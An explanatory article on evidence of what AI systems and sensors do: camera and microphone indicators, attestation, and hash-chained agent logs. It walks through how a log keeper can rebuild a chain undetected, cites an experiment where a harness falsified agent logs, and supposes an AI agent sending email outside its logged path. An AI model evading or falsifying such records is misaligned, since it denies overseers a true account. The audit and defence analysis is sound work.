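# Evidence of what AI systems sense and do: indicator lights, attestation and tamper-evident records

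## What counts as evidence that a machine sensed or did something

Evidence of what an AI system sensed or did is anything that lets a person check without relying on the system's own account. The person might want to know whether a camera was on, which program handled a recording, or how many emails a software agent sent last month. The evidence can be a light beside a lens or a chain of cryptographic fingerprints.

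A woman in a café sits next to a man wearing ordinary-looking glasses with a camera in the frame and a voice assistant that can answer questions about whatever the camera sees. He murmurs something and touches the frame. She wants to know whether the camera is running and, if it is, where the pictures go and what the assistant will do with them. Her only evidence is a small white light, which she may not know to look for. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind the Gap* that the light on one such product, Ray-Ban Stories, becomes imperceptible in bright surroundings and means nothing to people unfamiliar with it.

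The woman is a bystander, meaning a person within reach of a device's sensors who neither owns nor operates it. She can inspect only the outside of the glasses, from where she is sitting. The man is the user. He can open the settings, look through the saved pictures, cover the lens or take the glasses off, but he cannot see what happens to a picture once it reaches the servers of the operator, the company that runs the assistant. The operator usually holds the records. If the woman complains, a regulator or a court may become involved as an overseer, meaning someone entitled to check the system. An overseer can demand logs, documents and perhaps the device itself, but it was not in the café and has to rely on what somebody kept.

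These people also want different things. Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China. The bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and more say before recording began, than the wearers were willing to give. Design work often considers only the owner. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits its principles for trustworthy sensors to devices that people own and operate themselves. For surveillance by an institution, Do, Wu and colleagues argue that "building trust" is not even a reasonable goal, since the people being watched often did not agree to it and do not benefit from it.

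Three kinds of evidence can help. An indicator is a light, sound or on-screen mark meant to show that a sensor or an automatic function is active at that moment. The woman only has to notice it, but it leaves nothing behind, so an hour later she cannot prove that the light was off. An attestation (in full, remote attestation) is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, which someone can check from a distance. It suits the server that receives the pictures, since neither the man nor the woman can inspect that server in person. However, it identifies only the program, not what happened to a particular picture. A record is a log or file that somebody reads afterwards, and resolving a dispute about last month will usually depend on one.

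A system's own account is not independent evidence of what it sensed or did, because a faulty or dishonest system can produce the same reassuring account as a sound one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct.

### Hashes and signatures

Attestations and the better sort of record both rest on two pieces of cryptography.

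A hash function turns any amount of data, from a word to a week of video, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. The *hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists two properties that an approved function should have. It should be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find data that produce a given new hash, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Collision resistance matters most for logs, because without it the keeper of a log could prepare two versions of an entry with the same hash and swap them later.

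A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature protects the authenticity and integrity of data and prevents the signer from disowning them later, but does not keep them confidential. A signature can also be valid even if the signed data are false.

### A log of three entries

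A hash chain is a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, gives a typical design. Each row of the log stores a running number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which the system computes from the previous hash, the number and the row's contents. A checker can recompute the hashes from the first row onward and report the first mismatch.

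Suppose the assistant in the café keeps such a log. The entries and hashes here are invented, and the hashes are cut to four characters. (Four characters allow only 65,536 values, which a computer could search in an instant; SHA-256, the function in *aiAuthZ*, gives 64.)

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 camera on | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 14:03 picture sent to server | 7a1c | e94b |
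| 3 | 14:05 camera off | e94b | 30d8 |

If someone changes entry two to "14:03 picture deleted", the checker recomputes its hash and gets c265. The row still shows e94b, so the mismatch reveals the edit. A more careful forger might also replace e94b in row two with c265, which makes that row consistent. But row three still lists e94b as its previous hash, so the chain breaks there.

The forger can go on, however. Put c265 into row three as the previous hash, recompute that row's own hash, and the log looks like this:

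| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 camera on | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 14:03 picture deleted | 7a1c | c265 |
| 3 | 14:05 camera off | c265 | 5f07 |

Whoever keeps the log can change a row and recompute the values that link the rows, so that all the values agree and the checker finds no break. With a million rows, this only takes longer. An outsider who tampers with one row may not be able to do the same. Signatures do not help if the keeper also holds the signing key, since the keeper can sign the new rows too.

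A rebuilt chain can be detected if someone else holds a copy of the old final hash. If a regulator received the value 30d8 at 14:06, the log that now ends in 5f07 cannot be the log that existed then. This value is a checkpoint, which is a hash that summarises a log at one moment and is held by someone other than the log's keeper. The regulator does not need to have seen any entries, which is useful when they are private. Comparing the hashes shows that something at or before row three changed, but not what. A signature does help here, because a keeper who signed the checkpoint cannot later deny issuing it.

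Hash chains are older than AI agents. The company Surety has run one since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows the chain's current hash printed in *The New York Times*. Anyone with an old copy of the newspaper can check the chain against that hash.

How much a chain proves also depends on whom it guards against. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme to protect logs from an intruder. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine. After each entry, it hashes the key to make a new one and destroys the old one, so an intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds only the current key and cannot forge Wednesday's entries. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect this at the next contact. Cryptography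 cannot stop the intruder from controlling what the log records after the break-in. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a later mailing-list message in which Kelsey wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

An AI operator that keeps its own log is a harder case, because it can alter the log without breaking in. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logger is the log's only author, signs it, and can't be trusted. In its design, the logger issues a signed checkpoint with every new entry, and the people whose events are logged immediately pass these checkpoints to auditors. The auditors must compare the checkpoints they receive, or the logger could show the user one history and the regulator another. They must also examine the log, because a log is tamper-evident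 if later changes can be detected, though not prevented, and by this definition a log that nobody examines is not tamper-evident, even if it uses cryptography.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity when nobody has altered its entries. The café log lost its integrity when "sent" became "deleted". A log is complete when it records everything it should, and an incomplete log can still have integrity.

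*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's AI agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log of its emails. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, a separate server that every external email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The agent's log alone could not have revealed the discrepancy. Finding it required an independent record, meaning a record of the same events kept by a party or system that the AI system does not control.

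A checkpoint would not have helped either if the fourth email never entered the log, because it would have correctly hashed the three entries that were there. Zhao proves this. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and promises only the integrity of events that reach the recorder. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades a log's protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. This scale measures integrity, so a log with an email missing can still get the top grade.

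Dai and colleagues tested this on a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and usually writes its log. They gave the harness a hash chain and then made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the AI model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers arranged the falsehoods themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real logs are false, but it does show that a chain alone can't catch falsehoods introduced as the log is written. The invented sentences are also a failure that completeness does not cover. They violate what financial auditors call occurrence, the requirement that recorded events really happened.

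### Questions to ask of each case

Lights, attestations and logs look too different to compare directly, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

One test of evidence is whether anything ties it to the event. According to Do and colleagues, the light strip on a muted smart speaker has no connection to how the microphone captures sound. They prefer to link the indicator to the sensor's power supply, so that neither can change without the other. A log entry is less closely tied to the event, since it exists only because some software wrote it.

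Evidence differs in whether the person concerned can perceive or check it. A piece of tape over a laptop camera gives what Do and colleagues call perceptible assurance, because the owner can see that it works. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study whose participants strongly preferred a physical camera shutter to a light, because they could see that something covered the lens. People may distrust even a sound safeguard if there is nothing to see. Many distrust the mute button on a smart speaker, for example, and Do and colleagues note that this distrust can persist even when the mechanism does stop the microphone from capturing sound. The woman in the café cannot check a hash by looking at it, so she has to trust whoever checks it for her.

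A record's value as evidence depends on who writes it and who could change it afterwards. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another proposal for agent records, observes that if a tamper-evident log sits inside the operator's own domain, one still has to trust the operator. How independent the second writer must be is debatable. Zhao counts a mail gateway as independent when a different team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable if the worry is a faulty agent or a careless team. But if the worry is the firm itself, the second writer has to be outside the firm, because otherwise both logs come from the party under suspicion.

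One test of this evidence is whether anything could happen without leaving a trace. An indicator light fails if the camera can take a picture while the light stays dark. An attestation fails if the picture could end up on another machine that nobody attested. A log can be incomplete if the system has any way to act that avoids the recorder.

It matters who gains if the evidence is wrong. A common view, described by Do and colleagues, is that device makers are "honest but curious", meaning that they stay within the law and ordinary business practice but have strong reasons to collect data. This doesn't show that any maker has rigged a light, but it does mean that whoever designs the indicator often loses little when it fails. In the café, if the light stays dark, the company may gain a picture and the man may gain an unposed one, while the woman had no part in choosing how the light works.

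## Camera lights on laptops and phones

A laptop's camera usually films the person using the laptop. Unlike the light on camera glasses, the light beside the lens therefore has to warn the user about software that can turn on the camera, such as a program that an intruder installed or one that a school installed before handing over the laptop. Whether the user can safely treat an unlit light as proof that the camera is off depends on what switches the light on.

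### Three ways to switch on the light

A hard-wired indicator light runs off the same electrical line as the camera. Ideally that line is the power supply, so that current cannot reach the image sensor without also reaching the light. If the manufacturer built the circuit that way and the light has not burnt out, the camera is off whenever the light is off, and the user does not have to trust any program. Apple says in *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air, or MacBook Pro with a cover* that, on its laptops with a separate camera light, the camera can't activate unless the light also turns on. It does not describe the wiring there, and an owner could check it only by taking the display apart.

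In other cameras, software controls the light, either through firmware (a small program that runs inside the camera) or through a driver on the computer. An unlit light then proves the camera is off only if that software works properly and nobody has replaced it or instructed it to keep the light off. The user has to trust everything on the computer that could send the camera such an instruction. Weaver (2016), in *A Quick Note on Building Webcams*, complained that many webcams worked this way, which made their lights trivial to suppress.

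iPhones have no camera lamp at all. Since iOS 14, which Apple released in 2020, the operating system has drawn a dot at the top of the screen instead. The dot is green when an app uses the camera and orange when it uses only the microphone. For a missing dot to mean "camera off", the part of the system that notices the camera must work, and so must the part that draws the dot. So must the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory of every other program. Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, conclude that the original dots protect people only from apps that request the camera through Apple's intended route. That covers a nosy app from the app store. It doesn't cover software that has taken over the phone.

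### The MacBook light

In 2008 the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave each of its students a MacBook with software that let officials take pictures through the camera. Over the next 18 months they took more than 30,000. The first clue was the camera's green light, which flashed briefly with every picture. Some teachers who saw it flash covered the lenses of their own laptops.

Brocker and Checkoway (2014), in *iSeeYou*, studied a camera model that Apple used until about 2008. Its light shared a control line with the image sensor, which was supposed to prevent filming with the light off. They showed that a program without administrator rights could still film without turning the light on. The wire worked, but it carried a signal rather than power, and software determined whether the camera responded to that signal.

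Plenty of people had believed in the wire, including people who spied through strangers' webcams. Brocker and Checkoway quote one of them telling another on a forum that nobody could disable the light because it was "built into the hardware". (That such people keep asking about the light is some evidence that it bothers them.)

As a defence, Brocker and Checkoway wrote an addition to the Mac's kernel that blocked the instructions an attacker would need to send to the camera. Any program could send them before, but now an attacker needed root privileges, which give administrator control over the whole machine. The researchers thought this was in some sense the strongest defence possible in software, but still not enough, because malicious software with root privileges can replace parts of the kernel, including the defence.

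They recommended different hardware, which could help only future buyers. In one of their designs, the light and the sensor share a power supply. In another, the light responds to the signals that accompany the image data, so it stays on while the camera is sending images. They warn that a sensor's settings can often change what those signals mean, which would again let the camera record with the light off. The description "hard-wired" is therefore not specific enough for a buyer, who would also need to know which line the light is on and whether the camera can work without that line.

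Brocker and Checkoway's finding covers one generation of camera. They made no claim about later Apple models, so their paper is not evidence that the lights on today's MacBooks can fail in this way.

### The iPhone dots

Predator is a commercial spyware product that The Record, in *Predator spyware can turn off Apple indicators*, links to the surveillance of politicians and activists. In February 2026, Avraham and Ke, two researchers at the security company Jamf, reported in *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators* that Predator can keep both the green and the orange dot off the screen while it records. To do this, it must already control the phone completely, down to the kernel. Avraham and Ke stress that they were describing the spyware's behavior after a break-in and had not found a new flaw for Apple to repair.

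The dots were designed on the assumption that the operating system would stay trustworthy, and that assumption failed. It is reasonable when the concern is an app that spies on its user, and Avraham and Ke agree that legitimate apps cannot suppress the dots. But it is a poor assumption for a journalist or politician who worries that someone has broken into the phone. On the old MacBook, the attacker didn't need to break into the operating system at all. In both cases, the software that the indicator was supposed to expose could interfere with whatever controlled the indicator.

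### Apple's isolated indicator

The MacBook Neo, a laptop Apple released in March 2026, has no separate camera light. Like an iPhone, it shows a green dot on the screen. An ordinary on-screen dot would be a step down from the camera lights on other MacBooks, but Apple makes much stronger claims for this dot than for the original on-screen dots.

In two sentences of its security guide, under the heading *Mac on-screen camera indicator light*, Apple attributes the extra protection to a combination of system software and "dedicated silicon elements" in the A18 Pro chip. Apple says the architecture is designed to stop untrusted software, "even with root or kernel privileges in macOS", from using the camera without visibly lighting the indicator. According to TidBITS, in *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide*, this note was the only change in the guide's March 2026 edition. John Gruber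 pointed out in Daring Fireball's *Apple's Platform Security Guide Adds a Brief Note* (2026) that Apple gives no technical details of how this works.

All the more specific information comes from outside Apple. Gruber's Daring Fireball post *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera Indicator* quotes a text message from the developer Guilherme Rambo. According to Rambo, the indicator runs in an exclave, an environment separate from the kernel, and copies the dot directly onto the screen hardware. Even an attacker who controls the kernel therefore could not use the camera without the dot appearing. Rambo calls this design "almost as secure" as a hardware light.

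An exclave might help because it limits what the main kernel can change. A kernel normally controls which program may use which piece of memory, so whoever controls the kernel can rewrite nearly anything, including the code that draws a warning dot. Steffin and Classen found that on recent Apple chips, a smaller and more privileged program controls memory access instead. It divides the memory into domains and keeps the main kernel out of the protected ones. Exclaves run in a protected domain under a second, separate kernel. The main kernel can send an exclave a request, but it can't alter its code.

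A comment in the part of the kernel that Apple publishes describes a single function that starts a sensor and also causes "any indicators to display". If the main kernel has to use that function to get a picture from the camera, it can't get one without also triggering the dot. Apple has removed the code that would show what happens next, and Steffin and Classen could not determine how the dot reaches the screen. They guess from the names of some components that the protected side signals the display's own processor directly. They were studying iPhone software, several months before the Neo came out.

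Rambo's description of the exclave's location as a "part of the chip" could also mislead. The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025) reports from Apple's published code that exclaves, at least in Macs, have no processor of their own and run on the ordinary processor cores or the chip's neural engine. If so, exclaves are isolated by limits on what each program can access, not by separate silicon. Apple does not identify its "dedicated silicon elements".

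| Point | Apple's note on the Neo | Outside accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software with kernel privileges cannot use the camera without the dot | Gives this as the aim of the design | Rambo describes it as the effect |
| The indicator runs in an exclave | Does not mention exclaves | Rambo states it; Steffin and Classen infer it for iPhones |
| The dot reaches the screen without the main kernel | Silent | Rambo states it; Steffin and Classen speculate |
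| The microphone dot has the same protection | Covers only the camera | Rambo states it |

The design predates both the Neo and the Predator report, so Apple can't have built it in response to that report. In iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature keeps your camera and microphone more secure than ever*, Rambo names the M4 iPad Pro of 2024 as the first device to use it. Recent iPhones have chips of the same generation as the Neo's, but heise online reports in *MacBook Neo* that Apple's note covers only the laptop, and that it is unknown whether the Predator finding applies to iPhones with the newer chip.

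### What outsiders have checked

In early assessments of the Neo, Gruber called such indicators very secure, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the system "really well-designed" in *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The two assessments are not independent, since Schneier was commenting on Gruber's article. Gruber relied on Apple's two sentences, Rambo's message and an earlier essay about exclaves. None of them reported trying to defeat the dot.

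Stefan Esser came closer to a test, although of the layer underneath. In Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?*, Esser describes running the kernel that manages the exclaves inside a controlled environment, with a small change to simulate an attacker who had already got into one exclave. The altered code could crash this kernel. Esser also found that it lacked two common protections: it always loads at the same address, and it leaves certain internal pointers unguarded. He did not think that anyone could exploit this particular weakness. The experiment doesn't contradict Apple, whose claim concerns attackers in macOS, on the other side of the wall. But it does suggest that the wall's builders trusted the exclaves more than they needed to. (Esser's company sells the research platform used in the experiment, and training in how to use it.)

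It is debatable how reassuring the lack of a known breach is. TidBITS argues that Apple could not get away with lying about its security, because researchers and criminals constantly examine its products and would expose the failures. That is a fair argument about most of an iPhone or a Mac, but it is weaker here, because Esser reports that Apple's devices offer no way to look inside the protected kernel while it runs. The security conference Recon advertised the talk *Beyond XNU* (2026) as a way to help turn these black boxes "into something you can actually audit", which suggests that they are hard to audit now.

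### The dot against the lamp

The developer Saagar Jha agrees that Apple's dot is hard to bypass and thinks it's a good choice where a hard-wired light isn't available. But in a post that *The Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera Indicator* (2026) reproduces, Jha objects to treating the two as equals. The dot is still software, and attackers sometimes gain privileges beyond the kernel's, so Jha calls it "substantially less secure" than a wire. That seems right, though Apple has made a real gain by moving the indicator out of reach of a compromised kernel, which is where Predator operates. The user now has to trust only the exclave, the program that guards its memory, the chip and Apple itself. A properly wired power line would reduce that to the circuit and its maker.

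A hardwired indicator is also harder to correct. Owners of the old MacBooks could not rewire their cameras, whereas Apple can presumably fix a mistake in the Neo's indicator with an update. That also means users have to keep trusting Apple's updates. Apple's promise concerns "untrusted software", a term it does not define, and does not extend beyond macOS. One reader of the same post asked what would happen to the dot if the owner installed another operating system, which Apple permits.

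An on-screen dot can be hard to see because, unlike a separate lamp, it shares the display with everything else the computer shows. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that a program could fill that corner of the screen with the same green, so the dot would be on, as Apple intends, but nobody would see it. Gruber missed the dot even without such a program. The review machine had a green-and-yellow wallpaper and a transparent menu bar, and Gruber at first thought a camera icon in the menu bar was the only sign that the camera was running.

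The lamp on other MacBooks shows only camera use, but by Rambo's account the Neo's isolated system also protects the orange dot that shows microphone use. This matters because a spy may well prefer sound to pictures, and an owner can't easily add a similar lamp for the microphone. If Rambo is right, a Neo user gets a somewhat weaker guarantee about the camera than a perfectly wired lamp would give, but also gets a guarantee about the microphone, which other MacBooks' camera lamps don't provide.

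### Whether anyone notices

All of this concerns whether the light comes on. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, tested whether people see it.

Researchers invited 98 people to a laboratory, sat them at laptops with a blue light next to the camera, and told them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment the camera switched on for ten seconds. The participants then took a short test on paper in front of the laptop, and the camera recorded them for another ten seconds.

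Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened. Only 27 people mentioned the light or the camera for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper test. When given a list of possible events to tick, 45% reported the light during the computer task and 5% during the paper test. People may tick a box for something they never saw, so Portnoff and colleagues also checked the recordings. They found that 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test, close to the reported rates. Everyone who looked during the computer task did so within four seconds, so a longer recording might not have caught many more.

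The 5% figure is the worrying one because it applies to people who aren't looking at the screen, such as someone changing clothes in front of an open laptop. Repeated recording makes discovery somewhat more likely. If each recording had an independent 5% chance of being noticed, the chance of discovery would pass 50% at the fourteenth recording. That estimate is probably too high, because someone who overlooks the light once may well overlook it every time.

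People who see the light also don't always understand what it means. Of the 44 people who reported the light during the computer task, 20 did not tick the box saying that the camera had recorded them, though some may not have realised that they could tick two boxes. In a separate online survey of 492 webcam owners, 19 remembered their light coming on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them put it down to normal behaviour or human error, and the other had ransomware.

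Portnoff and colleagues then tested a more noticeable warning with 81 new participants. In addition to the light, 44 of them had a translucent red picture of a camera that flashed three times across the whole screen, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. During the computer task, 93% of this group noticed the warning, compared with 41% of those who had only the light. During the paper test, the figures were 59% and 5%. The red picture did not improve understanding, however. During the computer task, only 25% of those who had it ticked that the camera was recording, compared with 38% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

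The study is a decade old and used one model of laptop, which the participants did not own. The order of the two tasks never varied, and the red picture differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so it is unclear which of these mattered. The study doesn't show that people generally notice a mark on the screen more than a light. The Neo's dot is small, and nothing in the study suggests that people would notice it as they noticed a red camera filling the screen. The Neo may offer a way to make such a picture trustworthy. Portnoff and colleagues drew theirs with ordinary software and warned that an attacker with root privileges could remove it.

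An owner who trusts neither the indicator light nor the on-screen dot can cover the lens and see that it is blocked, but this protects them only while the cover is on. *Smart Webcam Cover* reports that 61.5% of 200 surveyed users sometimes forgot to put the cover back after using the camera. Apple advises against covers thicker than 0.1 millimetres because they can damage the display when the laptop closes, and tells owners to watch the light instead. Weaver prefers a switch that physically disconnects the camera, but warns that many switches only send the computer a request and that users have no effective way to tell which kind they have. A cover avoids this ambiguity but does nothing about the microphone.

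## Microphones that can be shown to be off

A laptop owner can block a camera with tape, but most covers let sound through. Some owners of smart speakers wrap them in towels or go elsewhere to talk. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) notes that these people can't tell how much the microphone still picks up. They want evidence that the speaker did not capture something, which is harder to supply than evidence that it did. A recording proves that a microphone was on, but the lack of one proves very little, since somebody may have deleted it or kept it elsewhere.

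A smart speaker's microphone normally stays on so that the device can detect a wake word such as "Alexa". The speaker is supposed to record only after it hears that word, but it sometimes mishears. *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants* (Ahmad, Akter and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 case in which Amazon's assistant recorded a Portland family's conversation at home and sent it to one of their contacts, because the software had mistaken their words for a series of commands. A mute button should prevent such recordings.

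### What a mute button does

In the weakest design, the mute button only changes a software setting, and a program then discards the sound or stops passing it on. The microphone still has power and delivers a signal, so anyone who can change the program can undo the mute. A better button cuts the signal by breaking either the line that carries sound data to the processor or another line the microphone needs to run. A button can also cut the microphone's power. Both methods protect against malicious software, as long as software cannot close the switch again.

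From the outside, all these buttons look the same. The owner presses one and a red light comes on. If the owner then says the wake word and gets no answer, the assistant isn't responding, but the microphone may still be on. Amazon says that muting an Echo, its smart speaker, disconnects the microphone with a hardware switch. The switch is inside the case, as Do and colleagues point out, so owners have to trust Amazon. Some people instead unplug the speaker before a private conversation. Anyone can understand that this turns the microphone off, but the speaker can't be used until somebody plugs it in again and waits for it to restart.

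### Apple's switch in the lid

Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a circuit that disables a laptop's microphone whenever the lid is closed. A sensor detects the closed lid, for example from the angle of the hinge, and sends a signal to simple logic that nobody can reprogram. After a delay that may last up to half a second, the circuit disables either the lines that carry sound data to the main chip or a line the microphone needs, such as its clock signal. If the sensor needs calibration, the factory sets the sensitive values and locks them permanently. According to Apple, the design stops all software from using the microphone, even software with kernel privileges and the security chip's firmware. iPads since 2020 have a similar circuit that works when the user closes a compatible case.

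This is a better use of a wire than in the old MacBook camera, where software determined how the camera responded to the signal. Apple says software plays no part in the decision here.

But nobody can see the circuit working. When Apple extended it to iPads, the security company Sophos had to assume which sensor triggered it. CyberScoop called an early version a "power cut", whereas Apple's description mentions data and clock lines. An owner could test the circuit by keeping a closed laptop awake with an external display and starting a recording, but silence would not prove that it worked, because a software mute would produce the same result. People in the room can see whether the lid is shut, but that reassures them only if they know the circuit exists and trust Apple to have built it properly. The circuit also does nothing while the laptop is open and in use.

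### A microphone that runs on light

Do and colleagues wanted people to be able to see for themselves that a microphone was disconnected. They first interviewed ten people who avoided smart speakers mainly because of privacy concerns. Each watched videos of three paper mock-ups of a microphone without a battery. In one design, the user would power the microphone with body heat by touching it, in another by rubbing it, and in the third by opening a cover to let in light.

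The interviewees wanted a physical break in the circuit and a mechanism simple enough to understand. One asked about ordinary mute buttons, "how do I know it's actually muted?" Another wondered whether a coffee cup might set off the touch version, and two thought rubbing would take too much effort. Several also distrusted the indicator on the mock-ups, which one said could "just be a light that turns on when I touch the button".

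The researchers chose the cover and built a working prototype, Candid Mic, in a clamshell case. When the user presses a lever, a spring lifts the lid and light reaches a set of photodiodes in the base, which act as tiny solar cells. Five of them supply roughly a microwatt to the microphone and its radio circuit in the lid. The current flows through wires in the hinge that touch only when the case is open.

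A microwatt is far too little power for Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so Candid Mic sends its sound by changing radio waves from a separate transmitter nearby. Sound alters the thin microphone's capacitance (its ability to hold electric charge). This changes the frequency of an oscillator, which changes the radio waves that the device reflects. A receiver converts those changes back into sound.

Closing the case keeps light from the photodiodes and separates the wires at the hinge. Either alone would stop the microphone, and the user can see the gap between the wires. The case also has a small display that is magenta when unpowered and turns clear when powered, revealing green paper underneath. The display has its own two photodiodes, so it shows that light is reaching the case but doesn't confirm that current is reaching the microphone.

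Candid Mic addresses the threat of a remote intruder or manufacturer, who cannot open the case over the internet. It does not protect against someone who tampers with the hardware, and it does not limit what happens to sound the user chose to let in. It also needs steady light and special radio equipment in the room.

### What sixteen people believed

Sixteen people with privacy concerns about smart speakers then compared Candid Mic with the mute button on an Amazon Echo Dot. The researchers varied which device each person used first. For each device, participants watched an explanatory video, asked about the weather, tried muting and unmuting, and rated their confidence in two statements.

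| Statement | Median, Candid Mic | Median, Echo Dot | People who rated Candid Mic higher / equal / lower | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When muted, the microphone cannot hear me | 5 | 2.5 | 14 / 1 / 1 | W = 9.5, Z = −2.88, p < 0.01, r = 0.74 |
| When unmuted, the microphone can hear me | 4.5 | 5 | 0 / 10 / 6 | W = 0, Z = 2.16, p < 0.05, r = 0.88 |

The test (Wilcoxon signed-rank) ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size and checks whether one direction dominates. For the muted microphone, 15 people rated the devices differently, so the ranks add up to 120. The one person who favoured the Echo accounts for only 9.5 of that. The effect size r is larger for the unmuted microphone, but r leaves out ties, so in that case it describes only the six people who rated the devices differently.

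Chance is unlikely to explain why 14 of 16 people leaned the same way. But the participants already worried about smart speakers, and an unusually large share were computer scientists. The result provides little evidence about owners who don't worry, or about how long the confidence would last at home. Candid Mic and the Echo also differed in shape, maker and novelty, so the result doesn't show which feature of Candid Mic persuaded people. The researchers showed participants the gap in Candid Mic's wiring but did not tell them that the Echo has an internal switch, which may have lowered the Echo's ratings.

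The ratings also measure participants' beliefs, which in this experiment did not match whether the microphone was off. The real prototype was too sensitive to its position and lighting for people to handle freely, so the researchers used a stand-in with a display run by a hidden battery. A hidden microphone picked up participants' commands, and a researcher behind a one-way mirror passed them to Amazon's assistant, stopping when the participant closed the case. Participants were therefore confident in a lid that did not control the microphone. They were doubtful about the Echo, which did disconnect its microphone if Amazon is right.

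This doesn't discredit the design, because the working version does cut the power. But it shows that people can trust a visible gap in some wires even when it disconnects nothing. One participant had said of the wires that "potentially it could be deception", which was true of the version in the room.

### The switch and the window

Ahmad and colleagues tested the physical switch and the visible break separately. In their online experiment, 261 people in the United States who had used voice assistants imagined talking privately with a friend in a hotel room that contained one. Each person saw a virtual prototype of one of six designs. The mute control was either a switch on the device or a button in a phone app. The sign that muting had worked was a light, a message in the app, or a transparent window through which a microphone plug visibly connected and disconnected.

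A physical switch raised trust by 0.41 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.61) on a measure built from five-point ratings. It also increased people's sense of control and raised usability by about 11 points on a 100-point scale. The window had no clear effect on trust. Compared with the app message, it added an estimated 0.11 points (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.36).

The window may still help a little, but the result fits poorly with Do and colleagues' explanation that people trusted Candid Mic because they could see the break. Perhaps people need to hold a real device, or hear someone explain the break, before it matters to them. Or perhaps much of Candid Mic's advantage came from its lid, which people close by hand.

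Many participants seem to have assumed that a physical switch breaks a circuit. One wrote, "Hardware is always more reliable than software." Another wrote, "I can see for myself that the mic is definitely not connected", about a device that existed only as a virtual prototype. This trust is a little worrying, because a manufacturer could fit a solid-feeling slider that only changes a setting and probably win much of the same trust. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have a large responsibility to make switches do what people assume they do.

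They also raise the control paradox, in which people who feel in control take more risks. For instance, someone with a good mute switch might leave the microphone on during sensitive conversations. The experiment measured opinions, not behaviour, so it can't show whether this happens.

The imaginary hotel guest was also free to use the switch, but a visitor to someone's home often can't politely touch the host's speaker and has to judge by looking whether the microphone is off. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that visible feedback may matter more to these visitors than to owners.

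### Who makes the indicator

When people can't inspect a switch or a light, it matters who made it. Do and colleagues argue that an indicator is more credible if its maker's interests differ from those of the party it is meant to expose, which they call a separation of interests. Their example is the orange microphone dot on the iPhone. An app's developer may want to listen unnoticed, but Apple draws the dot and has little to gain from hiding what the app does.

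The Echo has no such separation, because Amazon designs the microphone, the mute button and the red light, and also receives the recordings. Amazon would risk a scandal by rigging the button, but someone worried about Amazon itself still has to trust Amazon that the red light means the microphone is off. *Friend's Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI's Screenless Future a Voice*, a PYMNTS article, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI is developing a screen-free speaker. That speaker would have the same problem if OpenAI also runs the assistant inside it.

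Even on the iPhone, the orange dot is only partly independent of the software that uses the microphone, because Apple makes both the dot and Siri. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (2026), the company collects data from Siri and Dictation if the user opts in. The dot is therefore better evidence about another company's app than about Siri.

A company whose interests are separate from the listener's has a motive to build an honest indicator, but it may not be able to build one that works. Apple had every reason to expose the Predator spyware, yet Predator still hid the recording indicator dots. Separate interests are unnecessary when anyone can check the mechanism. For example, an unplugged speaker is off no matter who made it.

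Do and colleagues propose selling smart speakers without microphones, so that owners can add one from another company. The mute switch would then come from a company independent of the speaker's maker. Owners would still have to believe that the speaker had no microphone of its own, and a hidden microphone is no easier to see than a hidden switch. Do and colleagues also describe LeakyPick, an existing system that monitors a speaker from outside by examining network traffic for audio sent unexpectedly. This provides an independent record of what the speaker sends, but it could miss sound that the speaker captures and stores.

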